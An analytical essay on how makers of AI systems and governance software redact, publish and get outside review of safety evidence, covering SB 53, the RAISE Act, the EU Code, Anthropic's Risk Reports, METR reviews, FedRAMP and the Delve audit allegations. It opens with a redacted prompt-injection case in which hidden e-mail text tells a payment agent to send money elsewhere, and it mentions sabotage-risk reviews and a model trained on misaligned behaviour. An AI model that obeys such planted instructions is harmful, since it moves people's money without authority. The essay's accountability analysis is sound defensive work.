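A redacted example from the e-mail filter's test might read: "The customer asks for a replacement lamp. A hidden passage of 38 words [removed] tells the agent to send 190 dollars to another account. The filter missed this e-mail in 3 of 20 attempts before version 2.5 and in none of 20 since." Zero misses in 20 attempts is still consistent with a true miss rate of about 15 percent, so the maker should test many rewordings before it publishes the passage itself. If any rewording gets past the filter, attackers could still make use of the original passage.

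Private test cases lose much of their value when models train on them. But if every case is private, outsiders can't tell whether the test was easy. A maker can publish a random tenth of the cases and replace them in the next round. If the filter later does much better on the published tenth, the maker will know that the score has stopped being reliable.

Attackers can use category totals to find where the filter is weakest, but the maker should still publish them if operators can respond to the weakness. If they can't, the maker could merge the weak category with a neighbouring one until a fix is ready, and say that it has done so.

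### Publishing evidence as well as conclusions

A maker could comply with all of this and still publish only its verdict on its own tests. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a verdict alone isn't enough for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Responding to discussions in September about how outside evaluators could verify AI companies' safety claims, Cotra wrote that those claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify, and that people most need much more concrete evidence. Cotra argues that outside evaluators should investigate the open questions as scientists would and publish as much as possible of what they find.

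Cotra gives three reasons for publishing. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the companies can contribute only if they have the evidence, and they gain much less from moving fast than the companies' employees do. Publication also exposes the evaluators to criticism, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator and publish a reassuring verdict.

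The last reason applies most directly to governance software. If a consultant hired by the gateway's maker calls the product "robust", a buyer has to trust the consultant's judgement unless the report also gives the test results. A buyer who can see that 4 of 50 scenarios failed can disagree with the consultant. Readers would still have to trust that the consultant didn't invent the results, which Cotra accepts as unavoidable.

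METR itself isn't completely open. Its August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had an appendix on methods but didn't include METR's prompts or code. Cotra attributes such gaps to limited staff time and to redactions that protect companies' intellectual property. She thinks a careful reader can still interpret the report about as well as its authors can. That may be true of the facts in the report, but without the prompts, a reader can't repeat the analysis or check whether different wording would have changed the answer.

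The security objection to publishing more is strongest for attacks that still work, because a person with no skill could use a published prompt to repeat what took an expert a week. The objection is weaker for counts and scoring rules. Trade secrecy is a reasonable objection when the evidence would reveal how a filter works, or when a testing company's income depends on a private collection of attacks. It is a poor reason to withhold a false-alarm rate, because a competitor could learn very little from it. Buyers could use the rate to find out, for example, that a filter blocks one in ten honest customers.

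Makers of many governance products can compromise by publishing a table with one row per attempt, which would give readers most of what Cotra wants. Each row would list the scenario, the category, the attempt number, the gateway's decision and whether money moved, but not the text of the attack. Anyone could then recalculate the success rate, see whether the failures cluster in a few scenarios and choose a different margin of error. The table for the filter's 1,000 attempts would fit in a small spreadsheet.

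## How redactions are decided, explained and reviewed

A maker can often decide what to leave out of a trust document before anyone writes it. Other documents, such as incident reports or risk assessments, already exist in full, and the maker publishes them with passages redacted. Readers have to trust the maker's reason for each redaction unless someone outside the company has seen the original.

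### From the full text to the public version

Suppose the maker of the example gateway has an internal incident report with this paragraph:

> On 4 May a thief obtained eleven refunds worth 14,300 dollars from Northfield Furniture. The thief attached a file with an overlong name, which made the approval screen show the wrong amount. Our on-call engineer dismissed two alerts without opening them. Version 2.6 fixes the flaw.

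1. The maker saves a dated copy of the full text and records its hash, so that nobody can quietly alter a passage after cutting it.
2. Staff propose each cut separately. They want to remove the customer's name, the sentence about the file and the sentence about the alerts.
3. Each proposal needs a ground from a fixed list. The contract with Northfield covers the name. Public safety covers the file, because 60 customers still run version 2.5. The head of the on-call team also cites security for the alerts, since thieves might learn that nobody reads them. Somebody outside that team should decide. If two people now have to open every alert, the sentence no longer helps a thief, and it stays.
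4. The maker puts a marker where each passage was, giving the type of information and the ground.
5. An outside reviewer compares the two versions and reports whether the grounds are true, whether the cuts are wider than they need to be, and whether a missing passage would change a reader's conclusion.
6. The maker keeps the original and restores a passage once its ground no longer applies.

The public version then reads:

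> On 4 May a thief obtained eleven refunds worth 14,300 dollars from [customer's name: contract]. [One sentence on the thief's method: public safety, until 1 September.] Our on-call engineer dismissed two alerts without opening them. Version 2.6 corrects the flaw.

Setting an end date for a redaction does the software maker little harm, because the method of theft it hides is dangerous only while customers are running the old version. Without a date, nobody has a reason to review the redaction again.

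### What the law allows

Three sets of rules for developers of the most capable AI models deal directly with redactions. They don't apply to a company that sells only a gateway, but it could copy their redaction clauses.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they release a new model. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for redacting allows, and the developer must keep the redacted information for five years. A marker reading "removed for security reasons" would give the justification but not the character, meaning the kind of information removed. SB 53 doesn't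 require developers to routinely send the unredacted original to any agency. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and would presumably ask for the original during an investigation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Many summaries describe an older version of it. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Later amendments rewrote the Act on California's model. The amended Act largely adopts California's grounds for redaction, its duty to describe each redaction and its five-year retention period, and appears to have dropped the express right of access.

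Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safety or security measures, and the Code doesn't require them to mark the removals. The EU's AI Office receives the full documents, with redactions only where national security law requires them.

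| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a cut | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Largely the same | Effectiveness of safety and security measures; sensitive commercial information |
| What readers learn about a cut | Its character and justification, as far as the ground permits | Largely the same | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |
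| Who sees the original | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | Nobody automatically, it appears | The AI Office |

Under the American rules, readers learn that text is missing but may never find out whether an official has read it. In Europe the regulator has the full text, but readers may not know that anything has been removed. A better rule would require redactions to be marked, as in America, and give the regulator a right to see the full text, as in Europe.

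None of the three includes embarrassment or damage to reputation as a ground for redaction. The European wording is the easiest to stretch to cover them, because a company could argue that news of a failure is commercially sensitive if customers might leave. "Trade secret" is narrower. It usually means know-how that is valuable because competitors don't have it, which would hardly cover the engineer's two dismissed alerts.

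### Anthropic's rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to aim for as few redactions as possible.

The policy lists four grounds for a redaction: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list opens with "include but are not limited to", so Anthropic can add grounds at any time, and the intellectual property ground extends to "other confidential business information". Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version, but it only aims to give a brief justification and warns that many justifications will be very high-level.

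At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Anyone who receives the unredacted report can compare it with the public version and complain, anonymously if they want, to the officer responsible for the policy or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. Few small makers could match this check, but the people doing the checking are still employees and may share the company's view of what has to stay secret.

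Outside review is required only when a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. A report is significantly redacted if it lacks information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that somebody with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions".

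That is a sensible definition because it concerns what a reader can judge, so one missing number could matter more than forty missing names. But only someone who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions can apply it. Under the policy, a report counts as significantly redacted if any one of Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, chief executive, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors) considers it so.

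A review is triggered only when both conditions hold, so Anthropic could redact most of a report without triggering one if it concluded that its models were below the threshold. The Trust can still request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, although that review may be private. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report when the commentary appeared.

If a full review takes place, the reviewer receives the report with only the redactions Anthropic needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve it. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The comments must cover the general scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons for them are right, whether they balance Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether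 any redaction is material to a disagreement between the reviewer and Anthropic. Reviewers may not reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

### Five redactions in one report

METR had asked the same four questions in a pilot review in October 2025, before Risk Reports became a requirement. It asked them again when it reviewed a report of 11 February 2026 on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of Anthropic or others. METR published that review on 12 March, according to its *Updates*.

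METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* counts five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic labelled four of them "intellectual property protection" and the fifth "public safety reasons". METR had the unredacted text, so it could check every label. It considered the four intellectual property labels appropriate, although one of those passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. For the fifth, METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

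METR did not object to the redactions themselves. It judged that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

This is good evidence about those five cuts but weaker evidence about Anthropic's redactions in general. Even if the five had been a random sample, finding no unjustified cuts among them would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with up to 45 percent of all redactions being unjustified.

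The imprecise label on the fifth passage matters because a wrong label can lead outsiders to ask the wrong questions, even when the redaction is reasonable. "Operational security" covers how a company protects and monitors its own systems, but a reader who sees only "public safety" would probably imagine instructions for a weapon.

METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out information it had shared only in private correspondence, though some of it was relevant. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4 percent of them. Staff then checked that the unscanned environments looked no more worrying than the rest. No footnote marks this kind of omission, because the information was never in the report. Readers know about the failed scans only because METR mentioned them in its review.

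METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers another report from February 2026, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The section had no marked redactions for METR to comment on, but its argument relied on evidence that wasn't public. A reader who judged openness by counting redactions would have rated this section as more open than the sabotage report, which had five.

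The example gateway's maker could easily create the same problem. If it writes "our tests found no serious weakness" but keeps the tests in a separate file, there is nothing to redact. The public version should therefore mark where it omits evidence that a conclusion depends on, even if that evidence was never in the original document.

### When the missing evidence matters

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report twice, under different terms. For the first review, published on 20 October, Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed these powers at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and reported that Anthropic hadn't used them. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but didn't change its conclusions.

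Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access, and they publish evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and access to internal tools. Akinai (2026) reported in a Japanese news article that Anthropic gave up its veto over their risk analysis. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

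METR published two documents on 5 November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. The second right is more useful, because readers who are told only that some confidential details were removed can't tell whether they are missing a name or the only evidence for the main conclusion.

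In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

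Anthropic could have blocked the October review completely, but it was published in full, whereas most of the best evidence was redacted from the November assessment. This is probably because the reviewers had seen different material. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal Risk Report. For the November assessment, METR had also seen internal data that Anthropic had never intended to publish. Closer access makes a reviewer's judgement better informed, but it can also mean that readers see less of the evidence behind it.

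Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This ground is hard to classify because a company might withhold a training method to avoid speeding up a dangerous race or to stay ahead of its competitors, and both motives can be sincere. An outsider can't tell from the redaction marker which motive applied. Even a reviewer with the full text can't tell why a passage was removed, but can judge whether it would really help another developer.

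METR wrote that much of the withheld evidence also had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain what it meant. This makes a verdict published without the evidence less satisfying. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because accountants agree on how to read invoices. But Cotra points out that researchers haven't yet agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will work against human control.

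### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The Risk Report is a more specific example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what METR found in the private version. Brinsa is a consultant and writes with some relish, but he quotes both Anthropic and METR.

In the public version, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up in its research thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

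The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate of 1.97, but it left out the uncertainty. This mattered because 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below 2, and no measurement of research progress is that exact. A reader could reasonably have thought the estimate was 1.3.

The difference matters more because Anthropic's test for a highly capable model includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. (Doubling researchers' productivity might not double progress, which is what the policy measures, so a twofold productivity gain would not settle the question by itself.) Outside review of a significantly redacted report would have been compulsory if Anthropic had concluded that its models were over the threshold. Anthropic's own judgement on a close question therefore decided whether anyone had to check that judgement, and the public version made the question look less close than it was.

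Anthropic voluntarily let METR review the private version, which served the same purpose as the compulsory review. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models covered were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the August report got METR's opinion 83 days later.

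A safer rule would require outside review of any significantly redacted report, regardless of capability. At a minimum, Anthropic could require it when the threshold falls within the private estimate's margin of error.

### Who controls an outside tester's findings

Developers also decide how much of an outside tester's work reaches the public, and most arrangements give the tester less freedom than METR had in November.

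In its answers to a 2025 survey of AI companies, OpenAI said that it had the final say over which of its outside testers' findings appear in its system cards. Readers therefore can't tell how many problems the testers found. OpenAI's control is understandable, since the system card is its own document, but findings selected by the developer are weak evidence that the testers found nothing worse. It would help if the card stated how many findings the testers submitted and whether they could publish the rest themselves.

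OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's separate August 2025 report on GPT-5. In a later online comment, Sato, who works at METR, listed what was missing from the report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of it affected METR's conclusions. Such a list takes three lines and reveals almost nothing sensitive, so a maker has little excuse for omitting it.

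For a system card in September 2026, METR (2026) wrote a summary of its early assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. The sign-off means METR could refuse a misleading edit, but readers can't see what the draft said before Anthropic changed it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Participation was voluntary, and a company could withdraw. According to its announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

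| Document | What the developer could do | What readers learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system cards (2025 survey answer) | Choose which outside findings to include | Nothing about the findings left out |
| METR's report on GPT-5, August 2025 | Approve or block the text | A list of what was missing, given in a comment |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Withhold its non-public evidence, or withdraw | Nothing important missing unless noted |
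| METR's summary on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Edit the text, subject to METR's sign-off | That edits were possible, but not what they were |
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto it or redact any part | No veto and no redactions |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the best evidence missing, with a table |

A company's right to withdraw after seeing a draft can influence a report even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator knows that a harsh finding could lead the company to leave. Nothing suggests that this happened in the Frontier Risk Report, but readers couldn't tell from the published text if it had. An agreement would be more reassuring if companies could withdraw only before testing started, or if the evaluator could name those that left.

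The gateway's maker can put these terms in the contract when it hires a tester. The tester should be able to say that something was cut, what it was generally about and whether it affects the conclusion. The maker can ask the tester to remove confidential details, but it shouldn't be able to change the tester's rating or forbid the tester from publishing it.

### Can "security" hide embarrassment?

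The most obvious abuse of redaction is to call an embarrassing fact a security risk. This is hard to rule out because most descriptions of a failure are embarrassing and also carry some security risk. In the gateway's incident report, "our engineer dismissed two alerts" is mainly embarrassing, but the head of the on-call team could plausibly argue that thieves would learn something from it.

Anthropic redacted one incident in full from the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report. Readers who have only that version can't tell how serious the incident was, or whether the missing text would mostly help an attacker, help a competitor or make Anthropic look careless.

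The rest of the document counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour. The company published the eleven-month gap in its weapons classifiers. The other failures that thezvi discusses include unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. A company that mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment would probably have cut those too. But the public version would look much the same if a company published several bad incidents and hid the worst.

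METR's two reviews don't settle the matter because each covers only one section, not the report's redactions as a whole. Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees, the board and the Trust should have been able to read about the incident, so many people would know if the redaction were plainly improper. That access makes a crude cover-up risky, but it is less likely to expose a borderline redaction that everyone inside has come to regard as normal.

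Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the scope and transparency of redactions among the subjects on which its policy has changed since the previous report, so the rules are still developing. One useful addition would be a minimum description of any incident that a company redacts in full. The gateway's maker could publish something like this:

> We have withheld details of one incident that occurred between March and June. It affected the approval step, but no customer lost money. We have fixed the flaw in our product, but another company's product still has it. We will publish the details when that company fixes it, or by 31 December at the latest. An outside reviewer has read the full account and agrees that it doesn't change our conclusions.

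This gives a customer enough information to ask a sensible question while revealing very little to a thief. If even the affected component is too sensitive to name, the maker can leave it out and keep the other sentences.

The other checks vary in how well they stop the maker from disguising an embarrassing redaction, depending on who can see the original. A fixed list of grounds stops the maker from openly citing its reputation, but not from choosing "security" instead. A marker lets outsiders see that there is something to ask about. Keeping the original for five years matters only if somebody may later demand it, but staff who know that a prosecutor could compare the two versions have a reason to be careful. Of these checks, only outside review can test a label before readers rely on the document. In the sabotage report, METR could tell that the "public safety" label should also have mentioned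 operational security, which an outsider with only the footnotes could not have known.

If a small maker cannot pay a reviewer to read everything, a random sample is a fair substitute for checking routine cuts. Suppose a document has 40 redactions, 4 of them improper. A reviewer who picks 10 at random has a 70 percent chance of finding at least one improper cut, and one who picks 20 has about a 95 percent chance. But if only one cut is improper, a reviewer who picks 10 will miss it three times out of four. The reviewer, not the maker, should choose the sample, and should always read any incident that the maker has removed entirely.

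For each security redaction, the reviewer can also ask who the attacker is, what they would learn from the redacted text, and what they could then do. In the case of the overlong file name, a thief would learn the method and could use it to take more false refunds from customers on version 2.5. In the case of the dismissed alerts, an attacker could do nothing with the information once the maker has changed its procedure. If the procedure hasn't changed, the argument for secrecy is stronger, but so is the customer's need to know, and the maker should fix the problem within days instead of redacting it for a year.

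## Who may see the full evidence and how outsiders check it

Most people who depend on the example gateway will never get to read its unredacted documents, so the maker has to decide who sees which documents and how everyone else can check its claims.

### Four tiers of disclosure

| Tier | What the gateway's maker shares |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Guarantees, assumptions, known limitations, the sanitised walkthrough, test results by category |
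| Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement | The full audit report on the maker's controls, a summary of the latest attack test, details of incidents that affected them |
| Auditors | Source code, private test cases, attacks that still work, unredacted incident reports, interviews with staff |
| Regulators | Whatever the law requires, such as notice of an exploited flaw, and originals on demand |

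Documents shared with customers in the second tier are hard to keep private. Suppose each customer has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking a document, perhaps because a thief bought the product to get it. With 400 customers and independent leaks, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. With three auditors who each pose the same risk, it is about 3 percent. The maker should therefore share with customers only what it could tolerate becoming public, and share working attacks only with the auditors.

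Assumptions belong in the first tier because the furniture retailer's lawyers may sign the agreement and file the document where the engineer who sets up the refund system never sees it.

Evaluators of AI models divide their material in a similar way. In a post summarised by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a Canadian government institute argues for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method, but "selective disclosure" of dangerous datasets and jailbreaks.

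A confidentiality agreement can also stop people from warning each other. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed the terms to let these partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, under the usual norms of responsible disclosure. The gateway's maker should include a similar exception in its own agreement, because a retailer that discovers a flaw may need to warn its payment processor.

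### FedRAMP's rule for customers

FedRAMP certifies cloud services for US federal agencies. Its *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires providers to give all necessary parties, including customers, enough information about an unfixed flaw to make decisions based on risk. Providers must not, however, irresponsibly disclose specific details that "would likely lead to exploitation". The rule becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

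Providers report at least monthly. For each flaw, they give a tracking number, the time and source of detection, whether it is reachable from the internet and likely exploitable, an impact rating from N1 (minimal) to N5 (debilitating for more than one agency), and when they expect to reduce that rating. They must also add anything else they decide will help agencies assess or limit the risk. The list doesn't include the faulty component or the steps for exploiting the flaw.

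If a federal agency used the example gateway, the entry for the overlong file name that made the approval screen show the wrong amount might read:

> Flaw F-31 was found on 4 May in a customer's incident and evaluated on 6 May. It is reachable from the internet and likely exploitable. Its impact is rated N3 and is due to fall to N1 by 20 May. Until then, anyone approving a refund that has an attachment should first compare the amount with the original request.

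The agency can act on this, and a thief learns only that the flaw involves attachments. The flaw would count as "reachable" even if the gateway sat behind a firewall, because FedRAMP includes any flaw that data from the internet can trigger, and a customer can e-mail the file that triggers this one.

Providers must label a flaw "accepted", and explain why, if they won't have fully dealt with it within 192 days of evaluating it. An accepted flaw is close to a known limitation, except that the explanation goes to the agencies and the provider may choose not to publish it. The provider judges what is "sufficient" and what is "likely" to help an attacker. However, FedRAMP can demand the sensitive details during a review, so a provider that withholds too much may have to show it the rest.

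### What certificates attest

Most buyers will see a certificate or an audit report long before they see a test result. The common ones cover different things.

| Instrument | What it attests | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls over security and, optionally, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of processing. Type I covers their design on one date; Type II also covers whether they worked over a period | Customers and others with enough knowledge to interpret it, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
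| SOC 3 report | A similar opinion without the detailed tests and results | Anyone |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company manages its AI work through a system of policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and reviews that meets the standard | Anyone can usually see the certificate, but not the audit report |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | At the first level, the company's own answers about its AI controls; a higher level adds outside certification | Anyone, through a public registry |
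| Online trust centre | Nothing by itself. It is the company's own page of documents and certificates | Anyone, though some documents need an agreement |

None of these shows that the gateway blocks a large refund. Suppose one of the maker's controls is that a second engineer reviews every code change. The auditor picks 25 changes from the past year, finds a recorded review for each and reports no exceptions. If one of those changes introduced a bug that lets the gateway accept the same approval twice, and the second engineer missed it, the guarantee is false even though the audit report is accurate.

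Audit instructions show the same emphasis. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells auditors to look for training logs, check when somebody last reviewed a policy, and verify that independent assessments happen at least once a year. These checks are reasonable for a company that a buyer will depend on for years, but an auditor could complete all of them without sending a refund request.

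Certificates are still useful to the retailer, particularly if the gateway runs on the maker's servers, where careless staff could undo a good design. A full SOC 2 report is more useful than a badge on a website because it describes the tests and any exceptions. It can also list controls that the customer has to operate. The retailer should read these first because they are, in effect, assumptions. If the retailer runs the gateway on its own computers, the maker's report probably doesn't cover that installation.

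### The allegations against Delve

A certificate is also only as reliable as the evidence and audit behind it. In March 2026 an anonymous writer or group called DeepDelver accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of selling fake compliance. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusation was that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an information-security standard, and sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports.

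The accusation rests largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a post on a compliance vendor's blog, says that the drafts already contained the auditors' conclusions and test results. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* adds that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, including the same typing error. Honest audit firms use templates too, so this similarity is much weaker evidence than test results written before an auditor had done any testing would be.

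Delve denied the allegations. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve said that it doesn't act as an auditor, that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports, and that "we have never signed an audit report". This doesn't answer DeepDelver's question about who wrote the conclusions. Whoever signs a report takes responsibility for it, but may have done very little of the work.

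BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, sets out five roles. One party owns the thing being examined, one measures it against the criteria, one commissions the work, a practitioner gives the conclusion, and a reader relies on that conclusion. The owner may also do the measuring, but the practitioner must be someone else. If DeepDelver is right, Delve's software effectively took over the practitioner's job as well.

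The startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and WeMoral reports a class action. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations, so they remain unproven.

The case matters to companies that never used Delve, because DeepDelver also alleges in *Delve* that the company hosted trust pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place. A buyer looking at such a page would have had no way to tell that the measures were missing. IANS warns that liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it. Chio (2026), the chief executive of Coverbase, argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the case reveals a gap between what a report contains and what happens inside a vendor.

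The retailer can protect itself with an hour's work. It can ask the audit firm directly whether it issued the report, and ask the maker for the evidence behind one control. It should also use a test account to send the gateway a request for a forbidden refund of 2,001 dollars.

### Deeper audits and who performs them

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

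| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Recommended now as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller view of company-wide risk | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

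The levels would also help people reading audits of governance software, because "independently audited" can mean anything from reading the maker's slides to inspecting its servers. But a higher level isn't better for every buyer. The retailer might learn more from a narrow test of refunds than from a broad study of how the maker's board handles risk.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when any of them stops being true. An audit of the gateway could be valid for "version 2.5, default settings" and expire when version 2.6 is released. This would prevent a common problem with trust centres, which can show an old report beside a newer version of the product.

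Deep access is of little use if the auditor has a reason to be lenient. On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, RAND and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow rules for reporting the vulnerabilities they find, and Transluce wrote its disclosure policy to meet this requirement.

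*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. The standard's employment check misses people who recently worked for the company being evaluated, used to consult for it or have a job offer from it. An evaluator must disclose that a competitor owns it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage, since an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back.

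A waiting period, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for moves in both directions, would easily address the objection about job offers. The objection about future access is harder to address, because no contract for this year's audit can guarantee next year's. A maker could reduce the problem by hiring an evaluator for several years, with no right to cancel after a bad result.

The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), goes further on some of these points. It asks AI companies not to own or govern the evaluators who work inside them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree. If two evaluators see the same evidence and reach different conclusions, readers learn that the evidence is ambiguous,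 which they might not learn from a single report.

Outsiders often can't check whether an evaluator meets such conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to evaluation projects but had to infer their independence from outward signs because the contracts weren't public. The field is also small. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce as the first author of AEF-1, and Stosz also contributed to the proposal for assurance levels and to a Carnegie report on California's AI law. Some overlap is inevitable because expertise is scarce, but it makes agreement among these documents weaker evidence than agreement among documents with unconnected contributors.

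Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building each assessment around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. This approach would suit governance software particularly well, because a properly written guarantee is already a claim that evaluators can try to disprove.

### Access as a favour and access as a duty

Most outside testing of AI models still depends on the developer's consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims rest on tests by the companies or by assessors they have chosen.

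Ruberry (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Some people in Britain feared that Washington alone would review frontier models. The refusal wasn't permanent, since the UK AI Security Institute's December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

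Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can decide for each model whether to let testers in. When a result is missing, outsiders have trouble telling why. The company may have feared the outcome, disliked the terms or wanted to release sooner. Testers could help by publishing which models they asked to examine and how the company replied.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the alternative behind California's SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The companies' part is well under way. For verification, the report says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Since SB 53 doesn't require companies to routinely send unredacted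 documents to any agency, officials who want to verify a claim may first have to know what to ask for.

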